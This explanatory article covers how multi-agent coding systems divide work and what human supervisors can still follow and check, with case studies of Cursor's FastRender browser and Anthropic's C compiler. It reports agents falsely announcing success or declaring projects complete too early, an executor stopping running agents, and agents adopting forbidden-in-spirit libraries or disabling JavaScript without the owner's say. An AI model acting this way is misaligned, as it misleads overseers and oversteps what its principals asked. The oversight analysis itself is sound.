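# Multi-agent coding systems that plan and delegate: how agents divide the work, and what their human supervisor can still follow and check

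## How a coding goal is divided among agents, and what supervising it requires

A multi-agent coding system is software that splits a programming goal into smaller tasks, gives each task to a separate AI agent and merges the results into one program. A person writes the goal and is responsible for the result, but may do little or nothing in between. In 2026, companies used such systems on projects as large as a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into processor instructions), with sixteen to several hundred agents working at once. Most public accounts of these projects come from firms that sell the tools or the models. How much the responsible person can follow and check depends a good deal on how the system divides the work.

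### The parts

Each agent is built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. The model becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, runs it in a loop with tools. The model writes a request to open a file or run a command, the harness carries out the request and appends the output, and the model continues from there until it stops. The harness also starts the agents, passes messages, stores state and limits what each agent may do. It is ordinary code that a programmer can read line by line, which nobody can do with the model.

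A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. This window holds the instructions, opened files, command output and the agent's own earlier steps. When it fills, the harness has to drop some of this text or replace it with a summary.

Programmers keep their code in a repository, a shared body of files together with its history. A commit is one recorded change to it. People or agents who work on separate copies later merge their commits. If two of them changed the same lines, the version-control software cannot combine the changes and reports a merge conflict. In continuous integration (CI), a server automatically builds the program and runs its tests whenever the code changes. A green, or passing, CI result shows only that the program built and passed those tests.

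### A login for a web shop

In an invented example, the owner of a small web shop with no customer accounts asks a multi-agent system to add a login. She sets three requirements: an account locks after five wrong passwords, visitors keep their basket when they sign in, and the server never logs passwords.

A planner, which is an agent that splits a goal into tasks and assigns them, reads the shop's code and writes a list. The list holds an accounts table in the database, the password check on the server, the login page, the transfer of the basket, and tests of the whole. Some of this has to wait. Nobody can sensibly write the password check before the accounts table has a shape, but the check and the page can go ahead side by side afterwards. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides, gives an exact test for this. Write R for the set of files a task reads and W for the set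 it writes. Tasks A and B may run in parallel if

W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B) = ∅ and W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A) = ∅,

in other words, if neither task writes anything that the other reads or writes. A harness can apply that rule without any model. It does miss one kind of tie, against which the course also warns. The page and the password check live in different files, yet both depend on what the server answers when an account is locked. If the two agents guess differently, each piece passes its own tests and the login still fails.

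A worker is an agent that carries out one task. It typically gets its own copy of the repository and may have little other information. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a system built at Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor. Workers in this design have no view of the larger system and exchange no messages with one another. When a worker finishes, it commits its change and writes a handoff, a report to the planner that set the task. In Lin's design, the handoff covers concerns, deviations and findings as well as the work itself.

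Suppose the handoff on the password check includes a note that the count of wrong passwords is kept in memory and resets to zero when the server restarts. The owner would want to know that, but the note is in a text that the planner will process and she will probably never open.

The basket worker and the page worker both edited the shop's header, so an agent then resolves the merge conflict. CI builds the shop and runs the tests. A reviewer agent, which writes none of the code, compares the changes with the task descriptions. The planner reports that login works and that accounts lock after five attempts. Restarting the server unlocks every locked account, but no test restarts it, so all the tests pass. The owner reads the planner's message, tries the page once and publishes the code with this bug.

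### Why delegate at all

One agent could have done all of this in sequence, which is probably the better choice for a job as small as a login. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, part of the manual for its coding tool Claude Code, recommends a single session or simpler delegation for sequential tasks, edits to the same file and work with many dependencies. People delegate for two reasons, which justify different designs.

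Speed is the obvious reason to use several agents. Five can finish sooner than one if the tasks are separable, but if they aren't, the extra agents mostly produce merge conflicts. Using several agents also costs more, because they use more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. UT Austin's slides reproduce Anthropic's figures, in which a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. Those figures come from a system for research questions, so they are only a rough guide for coding.

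The other reason is to keep each agent's context small, which matters even if the agents run one after another. Every file an agent opens to answer a side question stays in its context window. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a programmer who needs to know how an existing service handles authentication while building something else. A subagent, which is an agent started by another agent and given its own context window, can read the relevant files and return only the answer.

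When work is split to keep contexts small, the answer each agent passes on leaves things out. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives a formula for weighing this loss against the errors that come with a long context. It treats a task as a chain of L steps, where step t fails with a probability ε(c_t) that rises with the amount of text c_t in the window. A single agent succeeds with probability (1 − ε(c_1)) × … × (1 − ε(c_L)), and the later factors shrink as text accumulates. Splitting the chain resets c, but each summary lowers the probability of success. In the paper's running example, agents reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps, while an agent that carries its whole history fails on 5% by the twenty-second transaction and 19% by the hundredth. With a loss of about 2% per summary, using one agent per transaction becomes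 more reliable than using a single agent at around 22 transactions.

Anchan and Sen chose those numbers to be plausible. They also ran a real ledger task with one model, measured the two kinds of loss separately, and used them to predict that a relay of five-step agents would start to outperform the single agent at a depth of 10 steps. The relay outperformed it at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they didn't test depths below 20, so the predicted crossover at 10 is unconfirmed.

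### Four arrangements

In the least structured arrangement, equal agents share a task list. Each agent claims an open task, does it, marks it as done and takes another. Two agents may try to claim the same task at once, so claiming must be an operation that only one of them can complete. In UT Austin's course, an agent claims a task by creating a directory, which fails if the directory already exists. Claude Code's agent teams use a file lock for each claim and keep a task closed until the tasks it depends on are complete. These teams also have a lead agent that writes the list, so their agents are not all equal. When all the agents are equal, none of them keeps track of the whole login, so the requirement about the basket gets done only if somebody put it on the list.

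In a fixed pipeline of roles, a designer passes documents to a programmer, who passes code to a tester, in an order that the system's makers set beforehand. The best-known early examples are *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) and *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023). MetaGPT passed structured documents from a product manager through an architect, a project manager and an engineer to a tester. ChatDev had pairs of agents converse through design, coding and testing, and carried only the solutions from one phase to the next. The large coding systems of 2026 mostly let a model divide the work as it proceeds. ChatDev has changed too. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release* of January 2026 replaced the "virtual software company" with a general platform on which users configure agents for any kind of task.

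The login example uses a planner with workers. The planner can revise the task list when a handoff contains new information, which a pipeline cannot do. Claude Code's ordinary subagents work this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, the main agent writes a message describing the task, and the subagent starts from that message without seeing the conversation so far. Anthropic's developer guide adds that intermediate results stay inside the subagent and only its final message returns to the main agent. The planner's context window limits this arrangement because every handoff takes up some of it. With enough workers, the planner has the same problem as a single agent that has read too much.

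Planners can be arranged in a tree. A planner gives part of the goal to a subplanner, which splits that part further and starts its own workers, and subplanners can have subplanners of their own. Cursor settled on this design for its browser. By default, Claude Code lets subagents start other subagents down to three layers below the main conversation. In an interactive session, the person gets back only the top subagent's summary.

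### What the levels lose

Agents at each level of a tree rewrite the text they receive. Researchers call any such transfer of text between agents a "handoff", whether it goes up or down the tree. In a tree with three levels, a requirement therefore goes through three handoffs before a worker reads it.

Suppose each handoff preserves a requirement with probability 0.95. The requirement then survives three levels with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, so about 3 of 20 requirements are lost on average. If a check at each level catches half of the losses, the probability rises to 0.975 per level and 0.975³ = 0.927 over three levels, and the expected loss falls to about 1.5 requirements. Both the 0.95 and the halving are assumed for illustration.

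The multiplication assumes that a requirement that survived one rewriting faces the same 5% risk at the next. Actual losses can be lower or higher than this predicts. Some requirements are harder to state than others. If one particular requirement out of 20 always drops out at the first level and the other 19 always survive, the first handoff still preserves 95% of them, but three levels lose one requirement instead of about three. The risk can also grow from level to level, because a text that has lost its reasons and examples gives the next writer less information. Requirements in the same paragraph can also vanish together. The average loss then stays the same, but one project may lose nothing while another loses six requirements.

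A reviewer agent that runs on the same model as the worker may overlook the same things. Anchan and Sen therefore discount a checker's hit rate q to q(1 − ρ), where ρ is how much its misses overlap with the worker's errors. With q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the check in the illustration catches a quarter of the losses instead of half, and about 2.2 requirements are lost.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, gives direct evidence that repeated summarising causes most of the loss in handovers. Liu built 56 small text worlds whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. One agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. In a parallel chain, eight agents played one round each and passed on a 300-character note. After eight rounds, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four. When Liu let each note's writer consult the record of all earlier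 rounds, but kept the 300-character limit, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest. The agents had to work out the rules for themselves, so the experiment is more like workers reporting their findings up a planner tree than an owner's requirements being passed down it. Still, the person at the top of the tree reads a summary of summaries, as the later agents did in the chain that performed badly.

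Requirements can also lose their force as they are passed down, even when the text still mentions them. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents synthetic office tasks in which some condition forbade an action, such as a missing security approval for sending a document. A reviewer identified the obstacle correctly every time. A second step turned the finding into a handoff, and an executor that could not see the original policy then chose an action. Handoffs that carried the obstacle over unchanged kept it in force in every case. In one example, a rewritten handoff still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the executor asked to send the document. Compression over several steps weakened or dropped the obstacle in 97.2% of cases, losing details such as the order to stop, who could resolve the matter, or what the executor could do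 instead. Because preservation depends heavily on how the handoff is written, a single rate like 0.95 doesn't describe any particular system. When Sun and colleagues restored the full statement of the obstacle to a set of damaged handoffs, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% of runs to zero.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, tested three pipeline coding systems, including MetaGPT. They reworded benchmark problems that a system had already solved, without changing the meaning. The systems then failed on between 7.9% and 83.3% of them. They attributed 75.3% of the failures to the step from plan to code, where the plan left out detail or the coding agent misread it. *AgentAsk* (2025) sorts 824 annotated errors between agents, of which 36.8% are corrupted intermediate results and 29.1% are missing content.

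Coding has one advantage over Liu's worlds, because the repository itself is a record. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents halfway and had successors take over. Successors that received notes or the earlier agent's record needed 43% to 59% fewer steps than those that had only the code, but Liu, summarising the same study, reports a smaller effect on how many tasks were solved. An agent can read the code to rediscover much of what its predecessor did, but not that the owner wanted the lock to survive a restart. The obvious remedy is to give every worker the owner's original text along with its own task, though this takes up some room in each context window.

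### What the supervisor has to be able to do

The shop owner is the supervisor, the human responsible for what the system produces. To oversee the system, she must be able to follow what it does, check the result, trace a fault to its origin, and intervene in time.

Following the work means knowing, while it is going on, which agent is doing what and why. Claude Code lists running subagents in a panel, and the user can open any subagent's transcript. By default, up to 20 subagents can run at once. That is too many transcripts to read as they grow, so in practice the user reads summaries and opens a transcript now and then.

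To check agents' work, a supervisor needs evidence that does not come from those agents. The planner's closing message about the login does not meet that standard. Tests that the workers wrote themselves are weak evidence, because a worker that misread a requirement will test for its misreading. A held-out test suite, which the agents never saw, is much stronger evidence. Step names in a log, such as "plan approved", can easily mislead a supervisor into thinking that a check took place. In Claude Code's agent teams, a teammate in planning mode sends its plan to the lead for approval, but the software approves the plan on arrival without the lead reviewing it.

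Tracing starts with a reported fault, such as a customer finding that the lock doesn't hold, and works back to the agent and step that introduced it. In the example, the answer is in a worker's handoff, if someone kept it. Lin's team logged every message, system action and command output with timestamps to be able to replay a session. Claude Code stores subagent transcripts in separate files and deletes them after 30 days by default, so a fault discovered in the sixth week may have no record left beyond the commits.

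Intervening means stopping or redirecting an agent before it does damage, or at least before other agents build on its mistake. In Claude Code, a supervisor can press a key to stop a subagent, though the key is of little use if they aren't following the subagent's work. Claude Code also has permission prompts, which make an agent wait for a person's consent before it takes a particular action.

A system can support one of these abilities and undermine another. When Sun and colleagues left the damaged handoffs unchanged but told the executor to check for authorisation before acting, forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs still misstated the obstacle. A supervisor who checked only the outcome would have missed these errors, and the next agent to rely on the handoffs would have been misinformed.

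### Three measures of autonomy

Claims that a system worked "autonomously" can refer to at least three quantities. One is how long the agents ran before a person typed, approved or corrected anything. Another is the share of work the agents finished without a person. Measuring this requires a count of tasks and a standard for "finished". The third is the share of output that no person has read.

Suppose the agents worked on the login for six hours without input from the owner, 18 of the 20 tasks needed no human help, and she then read 300 of the 3,000 new lines. The three measures would be a running time of six hours, 90% of tasks completed without help, and 90% of new lines unread. The two percentages match only by coincidence. If she had read every line the next morning, the unread share would be zero and the other two measures would be unchanged. If she had instead approved a command every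 five minutes without looking at the code, the running time would fall to minutes and the unread share would rise to 100%.

Running time is the easiest of the three to record because the harness has a clock, but by itself it doesn't indicate quality. Agents can run for a week and produce a program that doesn't build. The finished share depends on who judges the work, and a planner is a poor judge of its own tasks. The unread share is the most relevant to checking and the hardest to establish from outside, because an approved change looks the same in the repository whether or not the person who approved it read it.

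## Cursor's web browser: a tree of planners and hundreds of workers

FastRender is a web browser that AI agents at Cursor wrote in a few weeks around the turn of 2026. Wilson Lin, an engineer at the company, began it in November as a personal project to see how far the newest models would get with a very hard task. Cursor then took it up as research into running many agents at once. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reports an interview in which Lin called the harness the real object of the research and the browser only an example. A browser is a good example because its many subsystems have to work together, public standards describe them in detail, and anybody can see when a page looks wrong.

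Lin wrote two posts about the project in early 2026, describing different stages of it. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, from 14 January, presents the browser and describes a system of planners, workers and a judge. *Towards self-driving codebases*, from February, covers more of the failed designs and ends with a system that has no judge.

### Equal agents and a locked file

Lin began with a single agent. He asked Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan of a browser engine without JavaScript support, then repeatedly told it to continue. According to Lin, it wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the plan, got stuck on complicated details and often stopped to announce success when it was far from finished. He then had an agent map how the browser's parts depended on each other, and manually started more agents on parts that could be built in parallel. Output rose,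 but the results were hardly better because the agents couldn't communicate or report problems with the project as a whole.

After a switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more closely, the harness could produce a simple browser without JavaScript. One agent would have been far too slow to build a complete browser. Lin's team wanted to know whether ten times as much computing would produce ten times as much useful work.

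Their first design for many agents gave all of them the same role and one shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and wrote down its choice. Before changing the file, an agent had to take a lock, which only one agent could hold at a time. Lin's agents held the lock for too long or never released it, tried to take it when they already had it, and sometimes changed the file without it. An agent could also crash while holding it. Even when the locking worked, agents spent most of their time waiting. Twenty agents got as much done as two or three, according to Lin's January version, or one to three, according to his February version, and more prompting didn't help.

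The team then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. Agents lost less time this way, but with nobody in charge, they still picked small, safe changes and left the hard parts alone, and the work went on for long periods without progress. Anthropic's C compiler project used task locks too, so the lock alone probably doesn't explain why Cursor's first design failed.

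### Putting one agent in charge

The second design had separate roles. A planner worked out the approach and listed what the system had to deliver. An executor then took sole responsibility for carrying out the whole plan and created tasks for workers. When the executor had finished, an independent judge decided whether the work was complete and whether to start another round.

Many of the coordination problems disappeared. But each round lasted until its slowest worker finished, and a plan fixed at the start couldn't change when workers ran into something unexpected. Some agents kept going in a useless direction until the next round.

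Lin's team learned about such problems from their logs, which were so large that they used Cursor's own AI tools to search them and to compare the agents' behaviour with the prompts. They found, for example, that many agents were running the same file-restoring command at once and interfering with one another. Searching for patterns is a sensible way to find faults that recur across hundreds of agents, but it is much less likely to find a mistake that one agent makes once.

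The team dropped the separate planner in the third design. One executor planned, assigned tasks and changed its plan as it went, and it no longer had to wait for every worker. They also dropped the judge, because agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to the end. To limit drift over long runs, the team had agents rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, and had them summarise their context when the window filled. They also put reminders of the goal in the prompts and encouraged agents to question assumptions.

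The executor then began to malfunction. It slept at random, stopped agents that were still running, did work itself, handed out only a few narrow tasks, failed to merge changes properly and declared the project complete too early. Lin blames overload, since this one agent had to plan, explore, research, assign tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results and decide when to stop. Overload would explain most of these failures, but the premature claims of completion could also result from removing the judge. Lin reports no run that tests the two explanations separately.

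The system in the January post doesn't match any single step of this sequence. Its planners explored the code continuously and could start subplanners, as in the final design. It also had a judge that decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and each new cycle started fresh. Lin reported at the time that planners still didn't wake up when workers completed their tasks, that some agents ran far too long, and that the system still needed regular restarts to keep agents from drifting.

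### The final tree, step by step

The design that Lin presented in February works as follows.

1. A person writes the instructions and starts the harness on a large machine.
2. The root planner, which is responsible for everything in the instructions, looks at the current state of the code and writes specific tasks. It writes no code itself.
3. If part of the goal can stand on its own, the planner starts a subplanner, which takes full responsibility for that part.
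4. A worker picks up a task and works on it in its own copy of the repository until the task is complete.
5. The worker writes a single handoff, including any concerns and departures from the task, and the harness delivers it to the planner that set the task.
6. The planner receives the handoff as a new message, fetches the latest code and may set more tasks, even if it had already considered itself finished.

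Workers can see only their own task, and a planner can't see whether any worker has picked up the tasks it hands out, or which one. Step 6 fixes the January system's problem of planners not waking up, but a worker's concern can still get lost on its way up the tree.

Lin showed Willison the screen of one running harness on 22 January. After almost 46 hours, nine planners working on the part of the project that handles CSS, the language that sets the look of a web page, had 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished. The screen showed task titles and a log of the commands that agents were running, which was too little information for anyone to follow 111 tasks.

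However, a person could probably have read the handoffs. With 232 tasks finished in 46 hours and one handoff per task, there were about five an hour. Lin put the project's peak at about 2,000 agents, with some 300 on each machine. That is about seven machines, which would produce about 35 handoffs an hour if they all worked at this pace. Reading those would be tedious, full-time work and wouldn't replace an independent check, but a supervisor would have learned of concerns and deviations in time to stop the run. Lin mentions people reviewing logs, but not whether anyone read handoffs as they came in.

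### A week without intervention

In January, Lin reported that the agents had run for close to a week and written over a million lines of code in 1,000 files, with hundreds of workers active at once. In February, he reported a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour and 10 million tool calls over one week, with no intervention needed once the system had started. He didn't make clear whether both posts describe the same week.

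Lin gave a higher peak figure in the interview with Willison, saying he believed the agents were making "thousands of commits per hour". The lower figure may count one machine and the higher one several. But in July Lin again gave roughly 1,000 an hour for the whole browser swarm, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, so that is the safer number. The average was much lower. The project had nearly 30,000 commits at the time of the interview, which would be about 180 an hour even if the agents had made them all in a single week.

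The lack of intervention is partly due to the harness. Lin told Willison that after giving the instructions, a person can only stop the run, not steer it. So a week without intervention means only that nobody stopped the run, though someone may have seen things they wanted to correct.

Lin gives a figure for only one of the three measures of autonomy, running time. He didn't publish the share of tasks the system finished without help, but he wrote that it made "the vast majority" of the commits, so people or other tools made the rest. It is unknown how much of the code anyone at Cursor read.

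People changed the instructions and tools between runs. They first asked agents to implement the web standards, and the agents went deep into obscure features that few pages use. Lin had taken for granted that a browser should be reasonably fast, but the agents balanced speed against other goals only after he added it to the instructions and enforced time limits. The agents often didn't notice when their code leaked memory or locked up, as a human programmer would have, so the team had to add tools for managing the resources each process used. Planners created few tasks when asked for "many tasks" and took on much more when asked for 20 to 100.

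The most serious mistake was giving the first, simple browser an architecture that couldn't grow into a full one. Lin calls this a failure of the initial specification and says the harness was merely following its instructions. He may well be right, but the explanation is hard to test, since after any bad result one can find something the instructions should have mentioned. In each of these cases, a person looked at the result, worked out what was wrong and changed the instructions or the tools. That work doesn't interrupt a run, so it doesn't count against the week without intervention.

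In a later run, the agents split the program from one large block into many self-contained packages. According to Lin, the repository was heavily broken, and the agents got it working again within a few days. This is the best evidence in his posts that the system can repair itself, although it comes from Cursor alone. A supervisor who looked in during those days would have found broken code and had trouble telling whether it was getting better or worse.

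### Speed at the expense of checking

Lin's team also made two changes for speed that removed chances to check the work. They had originally built an integrator, an agent with a view of the whole project that controlled quality and kept workers from all merging at once. Hundreds of workers had to pass every change through this one agent, and it became a bottleneck. The team tried different prompts and then removed the role. In January, Lin wrote that workers could already handle conflicts themselves. By July, Lin had changed his mind after seeing workers overwrite another agent's change or abandon their own, and the rebuilt swarm leaves conflicts to a separate agent.

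The integrator was a model and no substitute for a human reviewer, but a person could have used it to sample changes, hold some back or stop all merging at once. Without it, hundreds of workers push straight to the shared code, and other agents may have built on a change before a supervisor looks at it.

The team also stopped requiring every commit to be correct. Under that rule, a single typo or changed interface could halt the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix the error, and many got in each other's way over the same fix. Lin therefore let agents commit code with small errors, expecting other agents to repair them soon. He describes the resulting error rate as small and constant, with the code perhaps rarely completely clean, but gives no number. He also concluded that such a system needs a separate "green" branch, which an agent regularly copies from the main branch and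 repairs before release.

The reasoning is sound for throughput, but it leaves the checking to whoever takes the snapshot. At 1,000 commits an hour, a person who spends one minute on each can read 60 an hour, or 6% of them. If the rate really was in the thousands, the share drops to 3% or less. Reading all of the nearly 30,000 commits at this pace would take nearly 500 hours, or about twelve 40-hour weeks, and one minute is too short to understand most changes to a browser engine.

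### Whether it could be built

Two days after the announcement, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile FastRender. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported on 16 January that the compiler had stopped with 34 errors. Several recent CI runs on the main branch had also failed, some because of mistakes in the CI configuration files, but the recent batches of changes had all been merged anyway. The programmer checked the latest 100 commits and could not find one that compiled cleanly. Lin's post gave no build instructions and did not identify a version known to work.

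From this, embedding-shapes concluded that the browser had apparently never been able to build and that the agents had apparently never run the compiler. The evidence doesn't reach that far. At the peak rate, 100 commits are six minutes of work, and they make up about a third of one percent of the project's history. (The page's edit history shows that the first version gave no number of commits. embedding-shapes added "about 100" later the same day, and then a link to the tested commits.)

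Lin, posting as wilsonzlin on the forum Hacker News, replied that the harness can occasionally leave the repository in an incomplete state but does converge, and that he had merged a newer snapshot that fixed the builds and CI. In another reply, he acknowledged "some build errors" and said that the failing CI test had not been a standard check.

On 19 January, Willison (2026) reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a short post that borrows its title from Lin's, that he had successfully built the browser on a Mac. He followed instructions added to the repository within the previous 24 hours and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own blog was legible, though a quotation mark that should have appeared once was repeated. In the interview a few days later, Lin loaded Wikipedia,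 CNN and a GitHub page, and Willison found them usable if a little slow.

Willison later defended the project more strongly. In a Hacker News thread that lumpa opened, he wrote that the project had been able to build the whole time, that agents were constantly compiling it, and that people had mistaken failing CI for code that didn't compile. That can't be entirely right about the public version, because embedding-shapes had run the compiler and Lin had acknowledged build errors. It may be right about the agents, since each worker has its own copy of the code and can compile that while the shared version is broken. The log on Lin's screen on 22 January did show agents running the compiler's checks. Lin's announcement also included a video and a screenshot of the browser, which suggests that some earlier version had built.

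Lin's steady error rate could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose that one commit in ten breaks the build and that each break lasts for 30 commits. A given version then compiles only if none of the latest 30 commits broke it, which has a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At the peak rate, 30 commits take less than two minutes, so agents would fix every error within two minutes, but anyone who downloaded the code at a random moment would nearly always get a version that doesn't compile. A run of 100 commits in which none compiles would not be surprising.

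These numbers are invented, but the same calculation gives some reason to doubt Lin's statement to Willison that errors get fixed "after a few commits". If one commit in ten introduced an error and each error lasted for five commits, 59% of versions (0.9⁵) would compile, and 100 failures in a row would be practically impossible. Either errors were more frequent than that or they lasted longer than Lin suggested, at least in the commits that embedding-shapes tested.

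Most likely, the agents did compile their code, some versions worked, and Cursor published a broken one without noticing or without marking which version worked. A build on a clean machine would have caught this before the announcement. That check takes little effort, but it was left to an outsider.

Nobody outside Cursor can say for certain who repaired the public version. A Hacker News user asked Lin whether an agent had fixed it on its own, an agent had fixed it at his direction, or a person had fixed it. Lin didn't answer in the thread. Another user found a commit that seemed to involve Cursor's agent. embedding-shapes noted that the author names on the recent fixes kept changing and that one of them is the usual name for a person logged in to a rented server. But that name depends on how the machine is set up, so it doesn't establish who wrote the fix. The claim that agents alone produced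 the version Willison ran rests on Lin's word.

### Decisions the agents made

Lin had told the agents to build a browser from scratch, but they used a number of existing libraries. Some are uncontroversial, such as Skia for drawing and HarfBuzz for arranging letters, which other browsers also use. Others do part of the core work of a browser engine. Taffy positions elements in two common page layouts, and the project took code for splitting up HTML and matching CSS rules from Servo, an existing browser engine also written in Rust. Hacker News users found the libraries in the project's dependency file, and some concluded that the agents had only glued other people's code together.

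That charge goes too far. Lin listed the parts that agents were writing within the project, including the page structure, most of the layout code, page painting and text handling. Willison took the obvious display errors as a sign that the browser wasn't just a wrapper around an existing engine. Even one of the project's harshest critics agreed that the agents had done more than connect dependencies. But "from scratch" was still misleading, because the browser used borrowed libraries and its JavaScript engine was, by Lin's own account, a copy of his personal project that agents developed further.

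According to Lin, one agent added QuickJS, a ready-made JavaScript engine, because it needed an engine right away and knew that other agents were still working on the project's own. It noted that someone should replace QuickJS later. A programmer under pressure might do the same. But workers in this system are supposed to know nothing about the larger project, and Lin doesn't explain how this agent knew what the others were doing. It may have found out from the code, or this may have happened under an earlier design. Agents also decided to switch JavaScript off while the engine was incomplete, a decision large enough that the browser's owner should make it.

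Lin took responsibility for the libraries, telling Willison that he had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. A later run had explicit rules on dependencies and a list of forbidden libraries, which Lin says corrected the problem. A supervisor who can't read a million lines of code can still read the much shorter dependency file after each run, and could set up the harness so that an agent needs a person's consent to change it.

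### How good the code was

The most specific criticism of the code came from polyglotfacto, a Hacker News user who claims expertise in browser engines. He or she examined a design document that agents had written for the loop in which the browser runs scripts and redraws the page. The HTML standard treats redrawing as one task among others, after which the browser must run certain small jobs that scripts have left waiting. The agents' document put redrawing outside the normal tasks. Elsewhere in the discussion, polyglotfacto called the code a tangle and said the design could never support a real web engine.

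polyglotfacto was also offering Cursor their services, and the sweeping verdict on the code is one person's opinion. The point about the standard is easier to check, and it identifies a kind of error that the agents' own tests would probably miss. The agents had the compiler to tell them whether the code was valid Rust, and in the earlier stages they compared screenshots of pages with reference images. A page can look perfect in a screenshot while its scripts run in the wrong order. Copies of the web standards were in the repository, and agents often referred to them in comments, but nobody who knew the standards well was checking whether the design followed them. polyglotfacto argues that a judge agent can't take the place of a human who is responsible for a part of the code, and would have people settle the architecture and leave agents to fill in features under review.

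embedding-shapes made a different kind of reply, by building another browser. As Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent, which wrote 20,000 lines of Rust. The result displays pages with HTML and CSS and uses no outside Rust packages, though it does rely on the operating system for images and text. Willison puts FastRender at about 1.6 million lines, or 80 times as many. At an assumed reading speed of 400 lines an hour, a person could get through the small browser in 50 hours, while FastRender would take 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work.

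The comparison isn't a fair test of one agent against many. A skilled person steered the single agent throughout, the small browser was meant to do much less, and nobody ran both programs through the same tests. It does show that a million lines of code are poor evidence of progress towards a browser that displays a few pages. The smaller program is also clearly easier for its owner to understand.

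Cursor's claims about how well the browser worked varied. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) quotes the chief executive, Michael Truell, who wrote in a post with over six million views that it "kind of works". Another Cursor engineer, Jonas Nelle, told her that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it. In the January post, Lin called the effort real progress on an ambitious project but didn't say whether a reader could run the result. In July, Lin wrote more directly that the browser "succeeded as a proof of concept, but fell far short of polished software".

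The first half of that verdict holds for coordination, since hundreds of agents did work on one body of code for days and produced something usable. It is harder to say how much of a browser they built. A score on one of the public test suites that check browsers against the web standards would have been a better measure than the number of lines or commits, but neither of Lin's early posts gives one. When he tested the rebuilt swarm in July, he graded it on a held-out test suite.

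## Anthropic's C compiler: sixteen agents without a planner

In early 2026, sixteen agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler in two weeks, and none of them planned the others' work. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher on Anthropic's Safeguards team, described the project on 5 February in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He had given the same task to earlier models to find the limit of what they could do. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but it couldn't handle any large real program. With Opus 4.6, Carlini aimed for a compiler that could compile Linux.

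Carlini asked for a compiler written from scratch in Rust, compatible with the free compiler GCC and able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He also specified some of the design, such as an intermediate form of the program that the compiler could optimise in several rounds, but left the details to the agents.

### The loop and the locks

A few lines of code ran each agent in an endless loop, which started a Claude Code session with a fixed prompt, saved the output to a log, and started another session when that one ended. Without the loop, a model working on a long problem eventually stops and waits for a person to reply. In the prompt, Carlini told the model to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. He also turned off Claude Code's permission prompts. One agent accidentally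 ran a command that killed its own loop.

Every agent worked in a container, an isolated environment that limits the damage a bad command can do. A session went as follows.

1. The agent copies the shared repository into its container.
2. It chooses a task and claims it by adding a small text file, named after the task, to a folder of current tasks.
3. It does the work, merges in the other agents' latest changes and sends the result to the shared repository.
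4. It deletes the text file, and the loop starts a new session in a fresh container.

Git, the version-control software, settles competing claims by refusing changes from a copy that lacks the latest commits. The slower of two agents has to fetch those commits first and then finds the other's file. Each task has its own file, so agents don't queue for a single lock, unlike the equal agents in Cursor's failed design. Two agents can still claim the same task if they give it different names.

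Carlini provided no other means of communication. Merge conflicts were frequent, and the agents resolved them themselves.

### What took the planner's place

Each agent decided for itself what to do, and usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, such as a failing test. While many independent tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program, such as the database SQLite, to compile.

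The tests therefore served as a task list that no planner had to write or update. They also made difficult work harder to neglect, because a test keeps failing until somebody fixes the problem. Cursor's equal agents had no such list and stuck to small, safe changes. The lack of a list probably explains much of the difference, but the projects also used different models and harnesses, and nobody has tried either design on the other project's task.

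A planner also keeps track of what workers have already tried. Carlini's agents started each session without any context on the project, so he told them to maintain detailed README files and progress notes. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a review by an experienced compiler writer, found a README in each of the 32 source folders, averaging 560 lines. The total was nearly 18,000 lines, but an agent working on one part could start with the README for that part.

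The agents also had a familiar design to follow. Chris Lattner, who built the widely used Clang compiler, examined the project's published history in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He found that the first major commit set out the basic architecture all at once, and that it was a textbook architecture. Agents that know from their training how the parts of a compiler usually fit together need less coordination than agents working on something new. Shape of Code suggested that people might have written detailed specifications for the connections between the parts. Carlini's account doesn't support this, but outsiders couldn't check because Anthropic hadn't released the prompts.

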